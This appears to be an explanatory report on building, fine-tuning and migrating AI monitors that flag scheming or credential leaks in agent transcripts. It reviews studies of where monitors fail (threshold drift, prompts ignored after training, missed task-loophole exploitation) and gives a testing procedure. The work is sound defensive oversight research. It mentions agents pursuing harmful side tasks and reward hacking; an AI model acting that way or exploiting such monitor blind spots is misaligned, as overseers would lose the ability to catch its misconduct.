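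It does include one such comparison for a fine-tuned monitor, which scored 0.903 with reasoning and 0.902 without it. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that training can remove much of the need for reasoning.

Fine-tuning could also ruin the scores. Every benign training case was labeled 1 and every scheming case 10. At the highest learning rate, about 87% of the model's answers were 1 or 10, which destroyed the ranking that the measure depends on. The researchers avoided this by training very gently. They regard the result as a lower limit on what fine-tuning can do, since they tried only the simplest recipes.

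### A hundred labelled examples

Apollo Research's prompts each contain one solved case. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) used prompts with 100 solved cases. Its monitors read a harmful request and a model's reasoning about it, then predicted whether the model's answer would be harmful.

A linear probe trained on the 100 labelled cases did better than both GPT-4.1, which was given the same cases, and o4-mini, a reasoning model. A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input, in this case activity recorded while the model was reasoning.

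This is weak evidence against using examples. The probe used information that was unavailable to any text monitor, and the reasoning often suggested the wrong outcome. One model called a request illegal in its reasoning and then answered it anyway. The test also had only 60 cases. Finally, the task was to predict from another model's reasoning whether it would refuse. No policy specifies that, whereas an operator's examples usually show what a policy allows and prohibits.

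Chan and colleagues also gave the task to seven computer science students. Those who had studied the 100 examples reached an F1 of 0.52, and those who hadn't reached 0.57. The difference is well within the variation between students, so the examples didn't help but didn't clearly hurt. Students who had seen them agreed with each other less, and some had picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning. One said that studying the examples properly would take 20 hours.

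Examples in the prompt can also make a monitor flag more harmless cases along with more misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 cases, in which every instance of misbehaviour has a harmless counterpart. Adding examples could lower the share of misbehaviour that monitors missed, but often only with many more false alarms. Asking monitors to quote evidence had the same effect on open safety violations.

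These monitors answered only yes or no, so the results can't show whether the examples improved their judgement or just lowered their threshold. Apollo Research found that its example shifted the scores but not the ranking, which makes a lowered threshold the more plausible explanation. If a monitor gives scores, an operator can get the same effect without examples by lowering the threshold directly.

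### Training on a single token

Operators with enough labelled cases can train the monitor instead, if the provider allows it. Chan et al. and Storf et al. each found that commercial fine-tuning services rejected their safety data, which is one reason most of this work uses open models.

Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models to answer a classification prompt with "1" or "0". The prompt contained the criteria and a transcript. They trained the models only on the answer token, with no reasoning in the training data, and then tested them on other tasks and prompts.

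Training Qwen3-8B on requests for help with cyberattacks improved its judgement of agents' behaviour, even when it used its native reasoning first. In that setting, its AUC (the chance that it scored a random harmful case above a random harmless one) rose from 0.84 to 0.94.

Surprisingly, training a model without reasoning improved its reasoning. When Martin and Roger had a trained model judge each transcript eight times, nearly all eight chains of reasoning mentioned a harmful side task, while the untrained model's did so only sporadically. The trained model also gave higher scores to the side tasks it detected. Scores for harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold.

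Single-token training did about as well as reinforcement learning with reasoning, and doing both in sequence worked best. Martin and Roger caution that they didn't tune the reinforcement learning much. On gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons, single-token training greatly improved direct answers from near chance, but the gains with reasoning on were small and inconsistent. The large improvement in reasoning may therefore be specific to Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning.

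The training also made the model less sensitive to its prompt. Its performance didn't change when Martin and Roger paraphrased the criteria or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0", and it labeled individual cases more consistently across the two formats than it had before training. An operator whose output format changes might find this as useful as the gain in accuracy.

The model can generate its own training labels. In one experiment, it labelled the transcripts with reasoning on, trained on those labels with reasoning off, and repeated this cycle five times. It then performed almost as well as a model trained on the true labels.

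### When training overrides the prompt

Insensitivity to the prompt becomes a problem when the operator changes the policy. Martin and Roger found two ways a trained monitor can stop following its prompt.

In one failure, called sticking, the model keeps applying the old rule under a new prompt. After being trained on harmful requests, the model was asked whether the user was French, and it still answered yes when the request was harmful. It had answered the question about the user correctly before training.

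In overflowing, the model applies a broader rule than the prompt states. A model trained to flag cyberattacks also began to flag chemical weapons and misinformation, although its prompt asked only about cyberattacks.

Both probably have the same cause. If every training case has the same question, the model can get every label right without reading the question. Reinforcement learning on a single template can have a similar effect.

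A standard benchmark may not reveal that a monitor ignores changes in its criteria. Martin and Roger's cyber-trained model scored 85.6% on IFEval, compared with 85.4% before training. IFEval can't detect this problem because it covers only the form of an answer.

Their remedy is to train the model on general instructions as well. This largely removed both failures and only slightly lowered performance on the original task. The order matters, because training usually averages the error over all the tokens in a batch. They had 3,000 classification cases with one token each and 200,000 instruction cases with about 4,000 tokens each:

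share of classification tokens = 3,000 / 800,000,000 ≈ 1 in 270,000

If the classification and instruction data are mixed, the labels have almost no influence. Martin and Roger therefore finished the classification training before starting the instruction training. The benefit remained after the instruction training at all three model sizes. Giving the classification cases more weight in a mixed batch also worked.

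Yang and colleagues saw larger failures after training on far more data, without the second stage. When they trained Qwen3-4B on one type of violation, insecure code, the share it missed fell from 59% to zero. But the share it missed of cases in which a coding model exploited a loophole in its task rose from 49% to 86%. After training on all 153,581 of their examples, the model still missed 70% of these cases. Another version, trained on cases where a model had given in to a misleading hint, missed few violations of any type but flagged 64–93% of harmless cases.

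### Learning the specification from a teacher

A different method trains a monitor to apply a long specification that it never sees. Researchers gave the full definition of scheming and its scoring bands to a teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each transcript, the teacher listed the suspicious actions, made the best case for the agent's innocence, made the case against it, and chose a score. When the score contradicted the known label, the teacher tried again with guidance based on the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded these explanations, and the researchers kept only the best for the training set.

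The student models trained on up to about 8,700 explanations, with a short prompt that left out the specification. Some were then trained with reinforcement learning, but most of the improvement came from the explanations.

On six sets of transcripts from outside the training data, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student outperformed three small prompted commercial models and its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The student could surpass the teacher because the labels and the grading had filtered out the teacher's mistakes. Larger commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 still outperformed the student but cost much more to run.

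This seems to conflict with the finding that fine-tuning Kimi K2.6 was no better than choosing a good prompt. The training data overlapped, but the Kimi monitors learned only from scores of 1 and 10, while these students learned from full explanations with a range of scores. Most of the students were also smaller, and smaller models probably gain more from being shown how to analyse a transcript.

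Because this kind of monitor has no specification in its prompt, it can't be sensitive to the specification's wording, but an operator also can't change the policy by editing the prompt. Operators can do that with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which learned to apply whatever policy it is given. Adding a new policy to the short prompt might work, but given the failures that Martin and Roger found, an operator would have to check that the monitor follows it.

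## What happens when a prompt moves to a new model

Operators often keep a monitor's prompt longer than the model they wrote it for, because developers release better models and withdraw old ones, sometimes at short notice. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would shut down GPT-4.5-preview in July.

Prompt transfer means taking a prompt that someone wrote or tuned for one model and using it on another. Studies of transfer seem to disagree about how much accuracy it costs, partly because they subtract different things. If A(M, p) is the accuracy of model M with prompt p, a study can report any of these:

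change after the move = A(new, old prompt) − A(old, old prompt)

gain over a plain prompt = A(new, old prompt) − A(new, plain prompt)

transfer gap = A(new, old prompt) − A(new, best prompt for the new model)

The first shows whether the service gets worse, and the second shows whether the old prompt is still worth having. The third, the transfer gap, shows how much a rewrite could add. It can't be positive, because no prompt beats the best one, so a study that reports only this gap can't show a gain.

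### From GPT-4o to o3

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, tested a move from GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, to o3, a reasoning model. They ran GPT-4o's prompts for five sets of programming problems on o3 without changes. They also developed a way to adapt prompts:

1. Search for the best prompt for each of the two models on 54 practice tasks.
2. Have GPT-5 compare the pairs of prompts and describe how the new model's prompts differ from the old model's.
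3. Have GPT-5 rewrite the prompt for a new task according to this description, without access to the test questions.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. For the last column, the researchers searched directly for o3's best prompt on each test.

| Test | GPT-4o, old prompt | o3, old prompt | o3, adapted prompt | o3, best prompt found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.10 | 92.27 | 97.15 | 98.37 |
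| MBPP | 79.80 | 77.92 | 80.44 | 80.86 |
| APPS | 12.00 | 32.67 | 36.44 | 36.67 |
| xCodeEval | 37.03 | 66.04 | 74.84 | 74.53 |
| CodeContests | 5.45 | 48.61 | 56.36 | 58.79 |

An operator who switched to o3 and kept the old prompt would have seen better results on four of the five tests. The transfer gap is negative on all five. On HumanEval it is about −6 points, or ten of the 164 problems, and the adapted prompt recovers eight of those ten.

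The measured gap is probably somewhat larger than the true gap, because the search for o3's best prompt used 50 questions from the test itself. The "best" prompt is also only the best one the search found, and the adapted prompt did slightly better on xCodeEval.

It also isn't clear that anyone had tuned the old prompt for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues say it can also be seen as a default prompt. They report that Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.70% on HumanEval with both GPT-4o's prompt and GPT-5's best prompt, and 68.7% with the default prompt, so at least one of these labels may well be wrong. If the old prompt was just a default, the gap shows that tuning a prompt for o3 helps, but not that a prompt tuned for GPT-4o does harm.

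Their test on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks, separates the two better. Tuning the prompt for GPT-4o raised GPT-4o's score from 15% to 18.75%, a gain of three tasks. On o3, the tuned prompt did no better than the default, so the benefit did not transfer, although a gain of three tasks is small.

On HumanEval, the gap was 0.4 points for o4-mini, another reasoning model, and 10.8 points for Llama-3.1-70B, which doesn't reason before answering. These results therefore don't show that moving a prompt to a reasoning model is especially hard.

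Rewriting a prompt carelessly can also give worse results than leaving it unchanged. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to improve the old prompt, giving it only that prompt and the names of the test and the new model, o3's score on CodeContests fell from 48.61% to 31.88%.

### Prompts tuned to another model's mistakes

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, moved prompts between 11 models on a classification task, which is closer to what a monitor does. The models read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. An automatic optimiser tuned a prompt for each model by repeatedly revising it in response to wrong answers. The researchers then tested each model on 400 cases, comparing the prompts tuned for the other ten models with a plain prompt.

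The transferred prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, so they were slightly worse than no tuning. A model gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of cases. On 400 cases, that means about 38 changed answers and a net loss of about six correct ones.

In the same experiment, a prompt's effect on one model was a poor predictor of its effect on another. Chlenski and colleagues gave all 11 models ten alternative prompts and recorded how far each prompt moved each case towards or away from a label. The shifts in one model explained only about 9% of the variation in the shifts in another. The figure was no higher for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even though their predictions under a shared prompt matched closely (84%). So an operator who has checked which transcripts an edit affects on the old model still can't reliably tell which ones it will affect on the new model.

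All the answers came from first-token probabilities, with no reasoning beforehand, so a reasoning model might respond differently to a transferred prompt.

Transfer looks more useful in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, by Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026). They used six optimisers to tune prompts for eight models on chess puzzles, starting from a single line that asked for the best move. They then took the best prompt from each of seven models and tested it on the seven models it wasn't tuned for, using 559 puzzles. Of these 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy compared with the single line, 16 lowered it and two made no difference.

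Much of this success comes from one prompt, tuned for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves and writes no text. That prompt improved all seven other models, by between 0.18 percentage points (one puzzle) and 3.10. The remaining prompts raised scores in 24 cases and lowered them in 16. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles with Jev's prompt, compared with 14.5% with the single-line prompt and 16.3% with the best method for tuning its own prompt.

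The prompt with the largest gain on its own model came from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and it lowered accuracy in five of the seven other models. The best method for Flash Lite produced prompts that were about 78% solved examples, while the best one for Jev produced mostly written advice on chess. This suggests that general advice transfers better than examples chosen to suit one model, but two prompts are too few to establish this.

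The models also responded very differently to examples in the original tuning. An optimiser that only adds solved puzzles raised Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. With the single-line prompt, Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per position and Flash Lite about 14, which fits Yandex's explanation that an example can make a strong model stop reasoning too soon. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini also scored slightly lower with examples, though they wrote only about 12 tokens, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

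### Examples cut to the minimum

An operator who wants a cheaper monitor might cut the prompt down to what the current model needs. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tested how such a prompt performs on other models.

The experiment used six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to break a programming request into numbered requirements and combine these into a logical expression, following a worked example in the prompt. A program deleted pieces of the example one after another and kept each deletion only if the model's output stayed the same. On average, this removed 65% of the characters.

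The researchers then ran each shortened prompt ten times on each of the other five models. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 transfers produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. At temperature 0.5, 28 of the 30 did, with an average of 75.1%. These averages exclude the failed transfers, and counting failures as zero lowers them to about 57% and 70%.

The shortest prompts transferred worst. Llama-3.3-70B needed only 29 tokens of the example, and its prompt reached about 49% accuracy on the other models at temperature 0. Qwen-2.5-32B's 63-token prompt worked on none of them. At temperature 0.5, the program kept a longer example for Qwen, about 97 tokens, which worked on all five models with an average accuracy of 93.4%. Gemma-2-9B's 90-token prompt averaged 96.7%.

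A large model can fill in what a short example leaves out, but another model may fill it in differently. The study tested only two requests, so its exact percentages mean little. The general pattern is still a reason for caution about the shortened monitoring prompts that Apollo Research tested, because the next model may need text that could be cut without harm on the current one.

### Two products that had to change models

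Tursio is a search product that turns business questions into database queries. Its developers wrote the prompts for GPT-4-32k in 2023 and checked them against a large suite of tests. Tripathi and colleagues ran the same prompts on two later models:

| Model | Tests passed with the old prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.3% |

The developers then rewrote the prompts, and GPT-4.1 passed every test. Both scores of 100% are partly a result of revising the prompts until the tests passed, so the drop to 98% is more informative. That drop is small for a general assistant but large for a product that makes about 33 model calls per question.

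GPT-4.1 mostly failed where the old prompt didn't specify what to do. For example, it no longer sorted results by date when asked for a trend "over time" unless the prompt specified that order. GPT-4.5-preview also wrote messages such as "could not find" where a program expected a query. The new prompts specify the rules and format, and some grew from a few lines to a page. A monitoring rubric has similar gaps. If it doesn't specify whether a key in a test file counts as exposed, the old model may have consistently judged such keys one way, leading the operator to assume that was the policy.

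Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a smoother move. Their company, Verint, runs a service that uses documents to answer questions, mainly for call-centre staff, and handles 5.3 million chats a month. The service ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be withdrawn, so they tried the existing prompt on 11 possible replacements.

The first obstacle was output format. The two gpt-oss models, both reasoning models, could not reliably produce the XML (text marked up with tags) that the service needs, so the researchers ruled them out. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, which disappeared when the researchers added examples of correct output to the prompt.

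They graded answers with a language model and corrected for its mistakes, using a sample that three people had graded by hand. On the company's own questions, the grader accepted about 91% of correct answers but also 38% of wrong ones. A real change of d points in accuracy therefore shows up as only

(0.905 − 0.375) × d = 0.53 × d

The table shows the estimated change in correct answers from Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points after this correction, with 90% intervals in brackets. HotpotQA is a public set of questions.

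| Replacement | Company's questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | +5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | +5.5 (2.0 to 9.3) |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) |

Most replacement models did better than the old model when both used the prompt written for the old model. The replacements are newer and mostly stronger, so their better results don't show that the prompt suited them.

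The researchers also tried to improve on the old prompt for Nova 2 Lite. Amazon's own optimiser made HotpotQA answers 3.3 points worse. Two versions of a second optimiser gained 6.6 and 8.0 points on the company's questions, but the model also declined to answer more often, and neither version showed a gain on HotpotQA. Putting key instructions in capitals gained 2.6 and 1.7 points on the two sets, but both intervals include zero. Casey and colleagues conclude that the old prompt generalised surprisingly well. However, their tests could easily have missed a useful gain, because the intervals extend several points on either side.

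The two rows for Qwen3-32B are a rare comparison of the same inherited prompt on the same model with reasoning on and off. The intervals overlap so much that they give no evidence of a difference in accuracy. Reasoning raised the share of answers with unwanted phrases such as "according to the sources" from 2.1% to 7.5%, but on such a small test set the increase is only a few answers. The company chose Qwen3-32B with reasoning off.

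### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each study moved and what it compared the result with.

| Study | Prompt that moved | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o's prompt, perhaps a default | Best prompt found for o3 | 6 points lower on HumanEval |
| Chlenski and colleagues | Tuned automatically for another model | Plain prompt | 1.4 points lower on average |
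| Lesort and colleagues | Tuned automatically for another model | One-line prompt | 31 up, 16 down |
| Alfageeh and colleagues | Example shortened for another model | Output with the full example | 22 or 28 of 30 usable |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Written by hand and revised against tests | Old model, same prompt | 2–2.7 points lower |
| Casey and colleagues | Written by hand | Old model, same prompt | Mostly higher |

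Some of the disagreement comes only from the choice of baseline. The old prompt on o3 does better than GPT-4o but worse than o3's best prompt, so it can accurately be called a success or a failure. The chess study used the weakest baseline, a single line that almost any sensible advice could improve on.

How well a prompt works on a new model also depends on how it was made. An optimiser adds whatever corrects one model's mistakes, which another model may not make. A person writing instructions for a task usually includes more guidance that any model could use. Tursio's prompts fall in between, since its developers wrote them by hand but revised them until one particular model passed every test.

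The task accounts for some of the rest. Models solved only 6–32% of the chess puzzles with the single line, so good advice could help a lot. Tasks with a strict output format can fail completely when one detail is wrong, as happened with the gpt-oss models and the eight transfers that produced nothing usable.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that, in tests on 128,000 labelled cases, instructions about meaning transferred reliably between models, while rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting needed changes. If the same holds for a monitor, its definition and rubric would transfer reliably, but the tags around the score would need changes.

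The operator of a monitor first needs to know the change after the move, because it shows whether the new monitor misses more leaks than the old one. The transfer gap matters later, when the operator decides whether rewriting the prompt is worth the work. Recall at a fixed false positive rate could change a lot even when accuracy changes little, but none of the six studies measured it.

### What developers tell their customers

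Model developers also publish advice on moving prompts to a new model. They see far more use of their models than any researcher does, but they rarely publish the comparisons behind their advice and they want customers to adopt the new model, so the advice is best treated as practical experience.

In *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement Using the New Optimizer* (2025), OpenAI warns that contradictory instructions often lower performance, especially in reasoning models. Its demonstration starts from a prompt with planted contradictions, such as an instruction to prefer the standard library but use other packages if they make things simpler. GPT-5 wrote 30 programs with this prompt and 30 with an improved one. All 60 gave exactly the right output, but the contradictions reduced efficiency, since the improved prompt cut average memory use by 84% and running time by 12%. The demonstration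 didn't include a model without reasoning, so it can't support the claim that contradictions harm reasoning models more.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new family of models and start from the smallest prompt that does the job, instead of carrying over every old instruction. It recommends stating the goal and the criteria for success, removing step-by-step guidance unless the exact steps matter, and replacing the description of the output format with a separate feature that can enforce it. According to OpenAI, older prompts often prescribe too much because earlier models needed more help to stay on track.

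*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt (the standing instructions) of its coding agent, Claude Code, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* repeats advice to drop verification instructions written for earlier models, because they make Opus 5 check its work too much. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now refers readers to a separate guide for each model, and *Prompting Claude Fable 5* covers differences in reasoning effort and in how the model follows instructions.

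This advice is compatible with Tursio's experience, where the newer model needed a longer prompt. Tursio added rules that the model couldn't know, such as how to name columns and when to infer a filter, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly recommend removing directions on how to work. A monitor's operator can follow both by keeping the rubric and cutting the procedure. In Apollo Research's tests, cutting the procedure reduced performance only slightly with native reasoning set to high.

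Claude Code is also a weak precedent for a monitor. A monitor can't check its output the way a coding agent can run its program to see whether it works. It also has to match one operator's scale, whereas a coding task can have many correct solutions.

### The same request, a different prompt

A new model can receive a different prompt even if the operator hasn't changed a word of it. A request to OpenAI's Responses API has one field for instructions and another for input. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that, starting with GPT-6.2, the instructions go after the input.

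When a monitor's prompt has the policy in the first field and the transcript in the second, reversing the fields means the new model reads the whole transcript before it learns what to look for. If the policy ends with "Judge the transcript below", that instruction is now wrong because the transcript is above it. If the policy includes a solved case, that case now sits between the real transcript and the answer, and the model could mistakenly score the solved case instead.

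The new order might also help. Fu and colleagues improved compliance with format rules by repeating them just before the answer. But Qiu and colleagues found that misleading examples hurt one older model more when they were closest to the question. No published test shows which effect is stronger in a monitor. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by putting the policy in a developer message at the start of the input. OpenAI already recommends this for instructions that stay the same, because it makes repeated requests cheaper.

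Two other changes affect monitors that give a label without reasoning. OpenAI had listed classification among the uses for GPT-5.5 with reasoning set to "none", but it tells customers who use "none" or "minimal" to choose "low" on GPT-6.2. Customers also have to drop the setting that returns token probabilities. A monitor that scores each case by the probability of "Unsafe" will therefore have to reason, at least briefly, and then write a score instead.

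An operator who depends on a strict false positive limit would give up the kind of score that worked best for QwQ-32B in the Apple study, although GPT-6.2 is a much stronger model and may not need it. A probability threshold of 0.95 also has no equivalent on a scale from 1 to 10.

The new model also rejects the temperature setting, so an operator who used temperature zero to get more repeatable scores loses that too.

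### Moving a monitor to a reasoning model

None of these studies moved a judge's or monitor's prompt from a model that answers directly to one that reasons first. The move from GPT-4o to o3 was between models of these two kinds, but the task was programming, where a test determines what is correct. Verint switched reasoning on and off under an inherited prompt, but the task was question answering. Apollo Research ran real monitoring prompts with native reasoning off and on, but compared each model only with itself, whereas a real migration changes the model.

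Together, these results suggest that the rubric will probably still work, since instructions about meaning transferred well and a reasoning model still needs the operator's policy. It may work less well where it relied on the old model's default behaviour. When the rubric leaves a question open, the new model could answer it differently, and its reasoning may then make it confident in that answer. If the operator has trained the new monitor on labelled cases, it may not follow the prompt at all.

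Formatting errors are likely in the first days, but a missing score is easy to notice. Old instructions on how to reason probably won't reduce accuracy much, though they may make the reasoning longer and more expensive.

The greatest risk is that the new model will score differently. Apollo Research found that some models score more severely than others, and even a perfect transfer of the prompt wouldn't remove those differences. If the new model is more lenient and the operator keeps the old threshold, the monitor will let leaks pass even with sound reasoning and correct tags, and neither the output nor the error log will show the problem.

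## How to test a monitor after a change of prompt or model

In this invented example, an operator runs a credentials monitor that flags transcripts scoring 7 or more out of 10. The provider is about to withdraw the monitor's model, so the operator plans to run the same prompt on its successor. The same procedure works for a real monitor and for a change of prompt.

The operator randomly splits 1,200 labelled transcripts into a fitting half and a checking half, each with 500 harmless and 100 harmful cases. The old and new models both score every transcript with the old prompt, so any difference beyond random variation comes from the model. The operator has to collect these scores before the old model becomes unavailable. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells app developers to record the old model's outputs for the same reason.

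### The old prompt on both models

On the fitting half, the program can't read a score in 2 of the old model's 600 outputs and 21 of the new model's. Most of the 21 come from long transcripts, where the new model reaches its output limit before it writes a score. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice, reports a real case in which GPT-5.4 gave 14 empty answers, all after using the full limit of 2,048 tokens.

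Leaving these transcripts out would bias the comparison, because long transcripts are probably harder to judge. The operator should raise the limit and rerun them. If an output is still unreadable, the operator should score it by what the live system would do with it. If the system would let the transcript pass, the output counts as a missed leak. Here, the higher limit makes all 21 outputs readable.

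The rank correlation with the reference scores is 0.84 for the old model and 0.83 for the new one, so the new model seems about as good. The distribution of scores on the fitting half is quite different:

| Score | Harmless, old | Harmless, new | Harmful, old | Harmful, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 48 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| 6 or less | 495 | 475 | 22 | 12 |

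Some of the difference between two models' scores is random variation, which the operator can measure by running each model twice. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score 220 research proposals with the same prompt. The top 30% of proposals changed by 27% between the two models and by 18% between two runs of GPT-5.5.

### Refitting the threshold

At the old threshold of 7, the new model catches 88% of leaks, compared with 78% for the old one. But it also flags 5% of harmless transcripts instead of 1%. With 10,000 harmless transcripts a day, that means 500 false alarms instead of 100.

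Raising the threshold to 8 brings the new model's false positive rate back to 1% and lowers its recall to 73%. That is 5 points below the old model's recall at the same false positive rate, although the new model looked 10 points better when both models used the same threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in 18 comparisons of real models before and after an update. Their monitors were linear probes, not prompted models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it after the update. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A test of ranking alone would have missed these shifts because the AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

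Refitting a monitor's threshold requires only harmless prompts. Shire and Kim restored the target rate in the nine comparisons of their first phase by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts.

A newer model may score more or less severely than the one it replaces. In Zhang and Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. With a pass mark of 6, the two GPT models disagreed on whether to pass 32.7% of the proposals. After Zhang and Yang used 48 other proposals to convert the old scores to the new model's scale, the disagreement fell to 19.1%. The rest came from random variation and from proposals that the models ranked differently, which no change of threshold can fix.

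Refitting the threshold also fails if the new model gives nearly every case the same score. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, though it wrote specific comments on each. An operator should therefore check the distribution of scores before choosing a threshold.

A ten-point scale allows only coarse adjustments. The new credentials monitor can run at 5% or 1% false positives but nothing in between. Token probabilities, where a provider offers them, would allow finer adjustments.

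If several systems use the same monitor's score, the operator can convert the new scores to the old scale instead of resetting every threshold. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco that converts each new model's scores to a scale with fixed meanings. A threshold of 0.3 always flags 1% of harmless cases, and 0.5 always flags 0.1%. In a test on credit card transactions, the 1% threshold flagged 1.02% of legitimate transactions that Berlin hadn't used for fitting.

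### How many cases the check needs

The operator chose the threshold so that the new monitor flags exactly 1% of harmless transcripts in the fitting half. In the checking half, which was not used to choose the threshold, a threshold of 8 flags 7 of 500 harmless transcripts, or 1.4%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.9%, so the check neither confirms nor rules out the 1% target.

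Berlin gives a rule for planning the number of harmless cases:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here p is the target false positive rate and r is the acceptable error as a fraction of p. To measure a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point (r = 0.5), the operator needs 1,600 harmless cases. Measuring it to within a quarter of a point (r = 0.25) takes 6,400.

A monitor that raises no false alarms needs fewer. If its true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval:

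(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The operator needs 300 harmless cases with no false alarms to bound the false-alarm rate at 1%, and 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%. These bounds apply only to the mixture of cases tested. If the 300 cases come equally from five kinds of agent, each kind has only 60, so the bound for each is 5%.

Three hundred cases is also a minimum, and many good monitors would fail a test of that size because it allows no false alarms. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

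For recall, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

standard error = √(R × (1 − R) / n)

where R is the measured recall and n is the number of harmful cases. On the checking half, the new model catches 71 of 100 leaks at its refitted threshold, so the standard error is 4.5 points and the 95% interval is about 9 points either way. Halving it takes four times as many harmful cases. The formula treats the threshold as fixed, so it slightly understates the uncertainty in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

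### Testing the cases where the models disagree

The old model catches 79 of the same 100 leaks. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of the 8-point difference would be about 6 points, and the difference could easily be chance. But both models judged the same transcripts, which allows a more sensitive test:

| | New model catches | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model catches | 69 | 10 |
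| Old model misses | 2 | 19 |

McNemar's test uses only the 12 leaks on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 0.04

This is moderately strong evidence that the new monitor misses more leaks. An operator can plan such a test by estimating how many disagreements there will be and how they will split, as *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) did for an experiment on security agents. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the test needs roughly 15 disagreements if they split five to one, but about 70 if they split two to one. If the monitors disagree on 12% of leaks, the test needs about 125 harmful cases for the five-to-one split and 570 for the two-to-one split.

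The ten lost leaks are also worth reading. Suppose seven of them depend on whether outside contractors may see a key, which the rubric doesn't say. The operator can add a line to the rubric, but then needs fresh cases to check the revised prompt, because the checking half has influenced it.

### Testing several changes together

The operator might also want to make the monitor cheaper by turning off native reasoning, removing the worked example or compressing the instructions. A factorial test runs every combination of these choices, which gives eight versions. The table shows invented recall figures for the new model, with each version's threshold set to give 1% false positives.

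| Native reasoning | Instructions | No example | With example | Effect of example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Full | 73% | 72% | −1 |
| On | Compressed | 68% | 71% | +3 |
| Off | Full | 69% | 71% | +2 |
| Off | Compressed | 55% | 69% | +14 |

The current monitor has reasoning on, full instructions and an example, and its recall is 72%. Three changes would make it cheaper to run, and each has little effect on recall when tested alone. Turning reasoning off lowers recall by 1 point, removing the example raises it by 1, and compressing the instructions lowers it by 1. An operator who adds these up would expect a monitor with all three changes to reach 71%, but it reaches only 55%. Here, the reasoning, the example and the full instructions can compensate for one another, as parts of Apollo Research's prompts did, so the loss appears only when all three changes are made together.

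An interaction is a difference between differences. Averaged over the two kinds of instructions, the example adds 1 point with reasoning on and 8 points with it off:

interaction = 1 − 8 = −7 points

So reasoning makes the example less useful, as the hypothesis about redundant examples predicts. The example's average effect across the whole table is 4.5 points, but this average is a poor guide to its effect on any particular version.

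Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. With 100 harmful cases, if the versions are treated as separate samples, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the example's average effect and 6 for its interaction with reasoning. The interaction of −7 points could be due to chance, but the fall from 72% to 55% probably isn't. Scoring the same cases with all eight versions usually reduces these standard errors. An operator who can't test all eight should at least test the exact combination that will be deployed.

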